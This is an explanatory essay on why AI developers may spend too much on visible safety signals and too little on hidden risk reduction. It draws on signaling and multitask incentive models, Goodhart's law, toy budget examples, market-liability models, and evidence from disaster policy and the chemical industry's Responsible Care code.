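# Visible Safety Spending and Actual Risk Reduction at AI Developers

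## What is a safety signal, and how can it differ from safety?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta try to keep their systems from causing harm. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests, guard them against theft and watch how people use them. Outsiders see only some of this work. They can read a published safety policy, count the members of a named team, look up a grade on a scorecard or note a pledge, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power. They seldom learn whether an internal alarm works or how long engineers spent repairing it.

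Regulators, investors, recruits and the public reward what they can see. A developer may therefore have reason to spend on visible measures even where less visible ones would lower risk more. It is an open question whether this happens, how much risk reduction is lost if it does, and whether the benefits of visible commitments make up for that loss. Answering these questions requires distinguishing a safety measure's effect on risk from what outsiders conclude from it.

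### The information gap and the audiences

A developer knows far more about its own risks and precautions than outsiders do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Such information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The proposed auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, none of which outsiders can normally do. Some of the secrecy is legitimate because the details would help thieves and competitors, so publishing more cannot close this gap in knowledge by itself.

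A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what closer access can change. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section that rated the risk from AI-automated research and development as very low. METR read the section alongside additional non-public material and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the weak points was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave even more access by sharing their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

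Developers do not know everything about their own precautions either. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anyone could see during those months that Anthropic had classifiers, but that did not show whether the screening had gaps.

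So outsiders rely on signals. A signal is an observable act that they use to infer something they cannot observe, such as how much a developer cares about safety. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that any visible output can be a signal, including what a company leaves unsaid, and that companies cannot choose which of their acts others treat as signals.

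Each audience holds something that a developer wants:

- Regulators can permit a product, delay it, or write lighter or heavier rules. Governments are also customers, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy AI systems.
- Investors supply or withhold capital, and insurers decide whether to cover a developer's risks and at what price.
- Users and business customers bring revenue and can take it elsewhere.
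- Researchers and engineers can accept a job, refuse it or resign.
- The public gives or withdraws political support.

Rivals are a less obvious audience. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without believable signals of harmless intent, developers and states will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will overtake them. If he is right, one company's signal can affect risk at other companies. The same act can also mean different things to different audiences. A published test showing that a model has a dangerous ability may persuade a regulator that the developer tests thoroughly and an investor that the model is powerful.

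### What a costly signal proves

A signal that is free to send is easy to copy. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a free badge that freelancers on online platforms could use to show how many hours they had available. At first, workers who claimed many hours received more invitations and more contracts. Eventually 88.6 percent of workers claimed 30 hours or more regardless of how busy they were, so employers could learn very little from the badge.

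The classic account of how a signal can be hard to copy is a labor economics paper, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). It describes an employer who cannot tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In the model, half the applicants will produce 1 unit of value and half will produce 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but it takes money and effort. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive applicants *y*/2.

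Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive applicant studies, because that leaves 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. A less productive applicant does not, because studying would leave only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The employer's guess is then correct, since everyone with the education is worth 2. Any threshold *t* between 1 and 2 has this effect, because less productive applicants don't study when 2 − *t* < 1 and more productive applicants do when 2 − *t*/2 > 1.

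Education has sorted the applicants without improving them. If nobody had studied, the employer would have paid everyone the average, 1.5, so both groups lose in this example. A threshold of 1.9 would leave the more productive group with 1.05 and give the employer no further information. In his MIT lecture notes on the paper, the economist David Autor makes the general point that people can have a private incentive to produce information whose net social value is zero or negative. Spence accepted that sorting has value of its own because it helps put the right people in the right jobs, and that whether education is a wasteful way to sort them depends on the alternatives.

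A safety measure can work in the same way. It is a costly signal when outsiders believe it because a developer that did not care about safety would find it too expensive. A company whose leaders want safer systems gives up less of what they value when it moves good researchers from new products to safety, so its doing so is evidence of its priorities. But the sacrifice can prove only that the company was willing to make it, not that the safety measure works.

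The signaling value of a safety measure is what the developer gains from outsiders when they see it. Its risk reduction is how much it lowers the probability or severity of harm, whether or not anyone sees it. In the example, education has a signaling value of 1 because it raises the wage from 1 to 2, but it adds nothing to output.

The analogy with education is imperfect in ways that matter for AI. Spence's employer learns how productive each worker is after hiring and can correct a mistaken belief. Outsiders get little such correction about catastrophic risk, since a year without a disaster could reflect good precautions or luck. A wrong idea of what distinguishes a safe developer can therefore last a long time. Spending is also a doubtful test of care when companies differ greatly in size. A sum that would strain a small developer is minor for Google, and a signal that only rich companies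 can afford identifies the rich ones rather than the careful ones. However, Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so a record of kept and broken promises can help make their safety signals credible, as cost does in his model.

Spence also described a case in which everyone gets the education because anyone without it would earn the lower wage, so the employer learns nothing from it. Published safety frameworks are policies in which developers state which model abilities they treat as dangerous and which safeguards those abilities require. Outsiders could likewise learn nothing from these frameworks if every developer had one and outsiders checked only whether it existed.

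### Visibility and effectiveness

Safety work is visible if outsiders can observe and reward it, and hidden if they cannot. Either kind may or may not lower risk, which gives four combinations.

| | Lowers risk | Does little to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | An announced classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons | A higher score on a "safety" benchmark that mostly tracks general ability |
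| **Hidden** | Internal monitoring that stops an AI agent from misusing company systems | Internal monitoring that leaves some agents unwatched |

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure anything distinct from general ability. It computed an ability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by ability. MT-Bench, an 80-question conversation test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with ability and 79.8 percent with the computing power used in training. By comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A developer that simply trained a larger model would usually have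 raised its MT-Bench score, and could have advertised the rise as progress on safety.

This result is limited because the models are now old and many people would call MT-Bench a test of helpfulness in the first place. Still, the high correlation makes a higher score weaker evidence of extra work on safety. More capable models may still be safer in some ways. Ren and colleagues note that they are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm if used maliciously.

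A measure can also move to a different cell of the table without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's classifiers did so for anything that fell into the gap, and stayed there for eleven months. The hidden row is harder to illustrate because outsiders can't see what belongs in it, but developers sometimes disclose examples themselves. Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the contents of the same August 2026 report, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with access to sensitive resources.

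Critics often suspect deceit when a visible safety measure turns out to do little, and sometimes they are right. Safety-washing, a word modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting work as safety work, or as sufficient, in order to look safer than one is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists misrepresenting capability gains as safety improvements as one form. Ren and colleagues use the word more loosely, for techniques that people misconstrue as safety research, whatever the motive. The narrower sense is more useful, because accusing someone of intending to mislead is serious and requires its own evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, made such an accusation after Anthropic amended its safety framework, saying that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Part of her case is that Anthropic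 had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the everyday harms of present chatbots. Someone who ranks those harms differently could accept her facts without concluding that Anthropic was safety-washing.

A sincere safety team can also drift toward work that outsiders reward. Suppose a team has a free month and can either extend a published evaluation covered by scorecards or repair an internal monitor that outsiders will never hear about. The team believes in evaluations, and this one will bring praise and funding, so the team extends it. Risk may then be higher than it had to be, even though nobody has lied. Rosenstock warns against equating what a signal conveys with what its sender intended, since the sender may have had no intention connected with it. Because this team is acting in good faith, exposing bad faith would not help, but changing what outsiders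 reward might.

Some visible safety measures do reduce risk. A classifier that stops a would-be poisoner works just as well after the developer announces it. Spence's model allows for a similar case, in which education raises productivity. He noted that if it raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone invests in it, and it may no longer distinguish between people. Similarly, a safety measure that pays for itself, for instance by preventing expensive failures, is a poor signal of care, because a careless developer would adopt it too.

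### Goodhart's law

Even a measure that starts as a good guide to safety can lose its value once developers know that outsiders use it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general form of this idea, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It applies the idea to AI benchmarks, arguing that pressure to score well makes scores increasingly reflect optimization rather than the underlying ability.

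Take the share of harmful requests that a model refuses on a published test. At first a high share probably does indicate a safer model. Then scorecards begin to rank developers by it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, draws on a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant with four ways in which such a proxy can fail, and the refusal rate is open to all of them:

- *Regressional.* The developer releases whichever version scored highest, and part of that score was luck.
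- *Extremal.* The link between score and safety breaks at the far end. A model that refuses everything scores 100 percent, and its users leave for a less guarded one.
- *Causal.* Training on the test's own wording raises the score and leaves the model just as willing to answer the same request in other words.
- *Adversarial.* The developer reports the tests that its model passes and keeps quiet about the others.

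Only the last of these requires an intention to mislead. How quickly the measure becomes less reliable depends on the stakes attached to it and on how easily a developer can raise the score without doing the underlying work. Rosenstock calls the second factor fakeability.

### What *Decoding Intentions* recommended

The best-known application of costly signaling to AI is a 2023 policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. This is a wider idea than Spence's, since the price may fall due only if the sender breaks its word. They distinguish four mechanisms and attach an example for AI companies to each:

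| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Example for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public commitment makes retreat expensive | Release key information on training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | The price is built in from the start | Invest in trusted hosting services and testing facilities |
| Installment costs | The price falls due in the future | Commit to real-time incident monitoring and common standards for incident data |
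| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front and can recover the cost later | Publish impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

The advice to governments mostly aims to prevent misunderstanding between powers. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* urges policymakers to include costly signals in scenario planning and tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, and to treat them as one tool within a broader strategy. It also warns that officials who lack the context to assess a technology may misread the signals they receive.

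One of the brief's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The delay cost Anthropic potential revenue, and according to the brief, that loss made its commitment to safety more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to promises between states. It adds that a signal that would be credible if the sender's character were fixed can fail when leaders or their aims change. The same can happen when a company gets a new chief executive or new investors.

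Both works are about whether a sender means what it says and will continue to mean it. Neither the brief's definition nor its four mechanisms let an outsider tell whether a sender's action lowers risk. A developer could publish its internal audits in full, at real cost and in good faith, even though the safeguards they check do not work.

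## Why would a developer that cares about safety overspend on what can be seen?

A developer can be sincere about safety and still divide its safety budget badly. It wants to lower risk, but it also wants permits, capital, recruits and goodwill from outsiders. Visible work that lowers risk serves both aims, while work that outsiders cannot see serves only the first. Economists have studied the same problem among employees whose employers can measure only part of their work.

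### Rewarding one task out of several

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its main examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

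The model has an employer and an agent, and it works as follows:

1. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. More effort costs the agent more, and the cost of each further unit rises.
2. The efforts benefit the employer, who may be unable to observe that benefit.
3. The efforts also produce measured results, which equal effort plus random noise. For some tasks the noise is so large that the measurement carries no information.
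4. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result.
5. The agent works on each task until the pay for a little more effort equals its personal cost.

Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the agent does some of both. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast the cost of further effort on each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one task raises that cost for the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

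The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each extra unit of task 1. The numerator of the formula is therefore the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator reduces the rate when measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

In an example without noise, an extra unit of measured work is worth 1 and an extra unit of unmeasured work is worth 2. If each unit of measured work displaces a quarter of a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it displaces half a unit, the best rate is zero. If it displaces three quarters, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should penalize measured work even though that work is useful.

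The effect reverses when doing one task makes the other easier. It is not enough for the employer to value the two more highly together. If an extra unit of measured work leads the agent to do a quarter of a unit more unmeasured work, the best rate is 1.5, more than the measured work is worth by itself. At an AI developer, a team that builds equipment for a published evaluation may make internal monitoring easier, and praise for the evaluation would then encourage monitoring too. But the two tasks compete if the same few engineers must choose between them.

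Holmstrom and Milgrom also show why an employer may do best to offer no performance pay. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and does not mind how that work is divided between tasks, so under a fixed price the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk.

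They cite fast-food chains as evidence that businesses keep such rewards weak. Owners of franchised restaurants paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. In the model, a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the chain. This evidence fits the model but does not show how much damage a strong bonus would have done.

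A developer that cares about safety resembles the contractor, because it would do some hidden work without any reward. The large difference is that nobody sets the developer's total reward. The employer in the model chooses a single rate and takes the displaced work into account, whereas regulators, investors, recruits and journalists each reward the developer for what they can see. Even if each reward is modest, the sum may be far above what a single well-informed employer would choose.

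### A safety budget of 100

A small example shows how much this can cost. A developer splits a safety budget of 100 between visible work, *v*, and hidden work, *h*. Its risk reduction is

R = √v + 2√h.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of spending lowers risk by less than the one before. The 2 means hidden work lowers risk twice as much as visible work when the developer spends the same amount on both.

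An extra unit of visible work adds about 1/(2√v) to R, and an extra unit of hidden work adds about 1/√h. R is highest when these are equal, which requires *h* = 4*v*. The developer therefore spends 20 on visible work and 80 on hidden work, and R = √20 + 2√80 = 22.4.

Now outsiders add a reward of *s*√v, where *s* is the strength of the reward. The developer still counts all of the risk reduction, but it counts the reward as well, so it maximizes (1 + *s*)√v + 2√h. An extra unit of visible work is now worth (1 + *s*)/(2√v) to it. Setting this equal to 1/√h gives

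v/h = ((1 + s)/2)².

| Strength of reward, *s* | Visible work | Hidden work | Risk reduction, R | Budget needed to bring R back to 22.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 22.4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.5 | 22.3 | 100.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 | 111 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 156 |

The fall in R is the composition effect, the risk reduction lost when outside rewards shift a fixed safety budget toward visible work. At *s* = 3 it is 4.5, a fifth of the total. The developer accepts this loss because moving from 20 to 80 units of visible work raises its reward from outsiders by 13.4.

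Weak rewards do very little harm here because, at the best split, one more unit of spending lowers risk equally well in either use, so moving a few units makes almost no difference. A reward of 0.2 moves more than six units but reduces R by only 0.3 percent. A reward of 1 reduces R by 5 percent, and a reward of 3 reduces it by 20 percent.

These results depend partly on the assumption that hidden work is more effective than visible work. If R were 2√v + √h instead, the best split would be 80 visible and 20 hidden, and a reward of 3 would move it to 96 and 4. R would fall only from 22.4 to 21.6, because most of the money already belonged in visible work. The example illustrates how the loss arises, but nobody has measured these weights for a real AI developer, so it can't be used to estimate how large the loss is in practice.

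Another assumption is that visible work contributes nothing to hidden work. Suppose instead that half of every unit spent on visible work also counts as hidden work, for example because the monitoring team can reuse equipment from a published evaluation. The best attainable R is then 24.5. With a reward of 3, the developer puts its whole budget into visible work, but R is still 24.1.

The example also assumes that the developer's leaders value the two kinds of work in proportion to their effect on risk. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, finds that firms do best to hire managers biased toward hard-to-measure work, because the firms can then safely offer strong rewards for easy-to-measure work. In the budget example, leaders who gave hidden work four times its proper weight would exactly cancel a reward of 3 and return to the split of 20 and 80.

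Chaigneau uses this idea to explain why companies with environmental and social commitments often hire chief executives who believe in those goals but tie little of the executives' pay to them. A developer without safety bonuses may likewise rely on its leaders' convictions, which are harder for outsiders to assess than a bonus plan.

### When rewards enlarge the budget

Outside rewards may also lead a developer to spend more on safety overall. The risk reduction from this larger budget is the scale effect. In the example, R rises with the square root of the budget as long as the split stays the same. At *s* = 3, a budget of 100 gives an R of 17.9, compared with 22.4 without the reward. To make up the difference, the budget must grow by a factor of (22.4/17.9)², to about 156. At *s* = 1, it must grow to about 111.

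Whether the budget grows that much depends on what further safety work costs the developer. Suppose it now chooses the size of the budget as well as the split, and stops when another unit would cost more than it brings in risk reduction and reward together. Suppose also that it would have spent exactly 100 without a reward. At *s* = 3 the outcome varies widely:

| Cost of a further unit of safety work | Total budget | Visible work | Hidden work | R |
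|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 400 | 320 | 80 | 35.8 |
| Rises in proportion to the budget | 159 | 127 | 32 | 22.5 |
| Rises with the square of the budget | 132 | 106 | 26 | 20.5 |
| Developer cannot exceed 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |

If the cost stays constant, the reward adds 300 units of visible work without reducing hidden work. This is the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where effort on one task does not affect the cost of effort on another. A fixed budget is the opposite extreme, because each added unit of visible work displaces a unit of hidden work.

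In the two cases between these extremes, the budget grows, but hidden work still falls by more than half. When cost rises in proportion to the budget, the developer spends 59 percent more on safety and lowers risk by almost exactly the same amount as before. Most of the extra money offsets the worse split between visible and hidden work, but an outsider who saw only the larger budget would have reason to think safety had improved.

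Rewards for visible safety work probably reduce hidden work more when they draw on specialists' time than when they draw on computing power. A rich developer can usually buy more computing power, so it can run more visible experiments without taking much from hidden ones. It cannot quickly find more people who know how to secure its systems or investigate a subtle failure.

### Measuring the distortion as an angle

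In 2002, the economist George Baker proposed a general measure of how badly a reward directs effort. He represented the values of the tasks and the rewards for them as two arrows and measured the angle between the arrows. An angle of zero means that the reward for each task is proportional to its value. At 90 degrees, the reward gives the agent no useful direction.

Suppose an extra unit of visible work is worth 1 and an extra unit of hidden work is worth 2. The value arrow is (1, 2). A reward for visible work alone is (1, 0). To find the cosine of the angle, multiply the matching entries, add them, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths:

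(1 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ (√5 × 1) = 0.447.

This is an angle of about 63 degrees. In the simplest version of Baker's model, the agent works only for the reward, and the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts. The share of the greatest possible net benefit that the employer can obtain is then at most the square of the angle's cosine, which here is 20 percent. A reward that paid equally for both kinds of work, (1, 1), would reduce the angle to 18 degrees and raise the share to 90 percent. Doubling the reward for visible work would not raise the share, because it would lengthen the arrow without changing its direction.

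A developer that cares about safety responds to its own values as well as to the reward. At *s* = 3 in the budget example, it adds the reward, (3, 0), to its own values, (1, 2), and acts on the sum, (4, 2). The angle between (4, 2) and (1, 2) is 37 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.8, and R is 80 percent of its best value. At *s* = 1 the developer acts on (2, 2), the cosine is 0.95, and R is 95 percent of its best value. The square roots in the example make the cosine exactly equal to R's share of its best value. For this kind of developer, a stronger reward does change the direction it acts on, because the reward counts for more relative to the developer's own values.

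The angle depends on what extra effort on each task achieves, not on whether high scores and low risk tend to occur together. Well-run developers might be both safer and better rated, in which case public ratings would correctly identify the safer companies. Those ratings could still push every developer toward the wrong work if the easiest way to gain another point did little to reduce risk.

### When outsiders understand the problem

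A model of counterterrorism suggests that outsiders could not end the distortion by learning about it. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organization. Some countermeasures are visible to voters and work against one tactic, as passenger screening does against hijacking. Others, such as infiltrating the organization, are hidden from voters but work more generally, and might stop a hijacking, a bombing or a kidnapping.

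When a security measure targets one tactic, terrorists switch to another. Suppose an attacker has ten equally attractive targets and would succeed half the time at any of them. Protecting one target perfectly leaves the chance of a successful attack at 50 percent, because the attacker chooses another. Infiltration that breaks up a fifth of all plots lowers it to 40 percent. Similarly, a filter that blocks one well-known trick for getting around an AI model's refusals does little if people who misuse the model have many others.

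In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a government whose preferences differ from the voters' responds to elections by spending more on observable counterterrorism measures than is best for society. The excess is especially large when the government puts great weight on using office for its own benefit, when it cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, or when terrorists have many tactics to choose from.

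Voters may keep demanding screening even when they know they are getting too much of it. They can't tell a government that cuts screening to pay for infiltration from one that cuts it to give the money to its friends, so if they forgave the cut, they would forgive both.

A developer that shifts money from published evaluations to internal monitoring has the same difficulty, because outsiders cannot tell it from one that shifts the money to its next product. The budget example shows how strong the resulting pressure can be. Suppose outsiders understand the whole situation, so they expect every developer to put 80 into visible work and reward or punish only departures from that level. The reward then becomes 3(√v − √80).

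A developer that spends the expected 80 receives a reward of zero, and R is 17.9. If it alone moves to the best split of 20 and 80, R rises by 4.5, but its standing with outsiders falls by 13.4. Its total drops from 17.9 to 8.9, so it stays where it is. Like Spence's job applicants, it spends to avoid looking worse than the others.

All the developers would be better off if they moved together to 20 units of visible work and 80 of hidden work, and outsiders lowered their expectations to match. Each would then have a total of 22.4. But any one of them could return to 80 units of visible work, which would lose it 4.5 in risk reduction and gain it 13.4 in reputation. So an agreement to do less visible work would be unstable unless someone could check that the money had gone to hidden work.

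This argument weakens if outsiders can judge by results. Voters learn something when an attack succeeds, as do customers when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they learn much less about catastrophes that are rare or have never happened. The argument also depends on outsiders doubting what developers want. If outsiders knew that a developer shared their goals, they would have no reason to punish it for cutting visible work. A sincere developer faces this pressure because outsiders cannot tell it apart from an insincere one.

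Bueno de Mesquita suggests that voters can reduce the problem by making reelection more valuable, for example by demanding less from the government on matters other than security. This seems to conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak rewards, but their contractor would do the neglected work without extra pay, while the government might keep the money. The better advice for AI developers depends largely on how much hidden safety work they would do if nobody rewarded any safety work.

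### A market in which buyers can observe safety

Customers might correct the distortion if they paid more for systems that were actually safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes such a market, in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. For example, the firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or damage to their reputation.

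The provider first decides how many examples to collect for safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much to produce. More training makes accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but it invests in safety because a safer model saves the firms money, so they will pay a higher fee for it.

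In this model, the firms know how much the provider has invested and how that investment affects accidents before they agree on the fee. The provider may still invest too little for the industry as a whole because it receives only part of the savings. But competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's joint profit.

Tsoy does not analyze the case where firms cannot observe the provider's investment, but we can infer the result from the paper's model. The fee would depend on how much safety training the firms expected the provider to have done. Extra training would cost the provider money without raising the fee, so a provider interested only in profit would do none. The firms would foresee this and pay only as much as they would for a model with no extra safety training.

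Each firm would then do its own safety training, up to the level that paid for itself. The products would sometimes end up less safe, because the observable provider's training benefits all the firms at once and so the provider would have gone beyond that level. In other cases the products would be equally safe, but every firm would pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. Tsoy finds the same level of safety when firms use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and no provider adds safety training.

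Real buyers can observe only some aspects of safety. A travel agency can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about cancellations, but it can hardly test how the model behaves in situations that arise once in ten million conversations, or whether the provider guards it well against theft. Tsoy also considers several safety properties at once, assuming that spending on one takes nothing from the others. If buyers could observe only some of these properties, the provider would invest in those and neglect the rest because no one would pay for them. If all the properties needed the same scarce staff, there would also be a composition effect, as work on the visible properties would take staff from the others.

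Making the provider liable for accidents could restore some of the lost incentive. Tsoy finds that when buyers can observe safety, dividing the existing liability between them and the provider changes only the provider's fee, because the provider passes its share on to them. When buyers cannot observe safety, the division would matter, because a provider that paid for accidents would have a reason to do training that no buyer could see. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms, which are the only kind in Tsoy's model, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

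A safety requirement that regulators can check at one point in the supply chain may also reduce safety work elsewhere in it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for a particular use. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

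A simple version of their game shows how. The two companies share revenue equally, each unit of safety in the final product adds 2 to revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. The general-purpose developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist still makes a small profit if it reaches 0.9 alone. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9, while the developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this result and can leave both better off.

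Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies agree on how to share revenue before the general-purpose developer invests, so the developer can cut its safety work without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has invested, and they pay it less if it has invested less.

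## What happened in other fields that were judged on visible safety?

Economic models can show how outside rewards might misdirect safety work, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. Disaster policy, chemical manufacturing, heart surgery and restaurants provide better evidence because there are records of the harm itself: storm damage, toxic emissions, deaths and food poisoning. Researchers have compared these records with what voters, patients and customers could see.

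### Disaster relief and preparedness

A US president can spend money on disaster relief, such as compensation for farmers' lost crops, or on preparedness, such as flood defenses. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares both kinds of federal spending with results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every US county. To account for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, the study tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the government had spent more than usual there.

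An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share. Nationally, that is roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness seems to have been the better investment. When a county received 1 percent more preparedness money over two election cycles, its disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, that amounts to $49.4 million of damage avoided for $6.7 million of spending, or $7.37 per dollar. Flood defenses also keep working after the first cycle. Including those later benefits, Healy and Malhotra estimated a total of about $15 per dollar, assuming that the money could have earned 4 percent a year elsewhere and that the defenses lose 6 percent of their value each year.

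The government nevertheless spent far more on relief than on preparedness, and the gap widened. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, most of it on a firefighting program that Congress had expanded in response to terrorism.

The $15 figure is rough. Given the margin of error on the damage estimate, the saving in a single cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The main weakness is that the estimate is an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent projects first, the next project would save less than the average.

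Low visibility may also not be the reason voters ignored preparedness. They rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Grants to local governments won no detectable votes, even though they paid for work that residents could easily see, such as clearing debris. Large preparedness projects, which are presumably easier to notice, did no better than small ones. Voters may therefore reward money they personally receive, rather than anything visible. The data are too limited to tell, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage.

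Later work suggests that many voters would support preparedness if they knew more about it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that opposition to preparedness came from misconceptions or a lack of information about its advantages rather than inexperience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness.

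Publicity might help politicians win votes by spending on prevention. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in spending them. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favorable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since they could not rule out other causes. But public concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in answer to a slightly different question, 2 percent put hurricane protection first.

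### A voluntary code for chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In response, the American producers' trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to participate. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled none for falling short.

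In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the toxic release reports that US factories must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

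Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined. They also call membership a potential "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike.

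The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to join the program. Members might have found it harder to cut pollution for unrelated reasons. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that test had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

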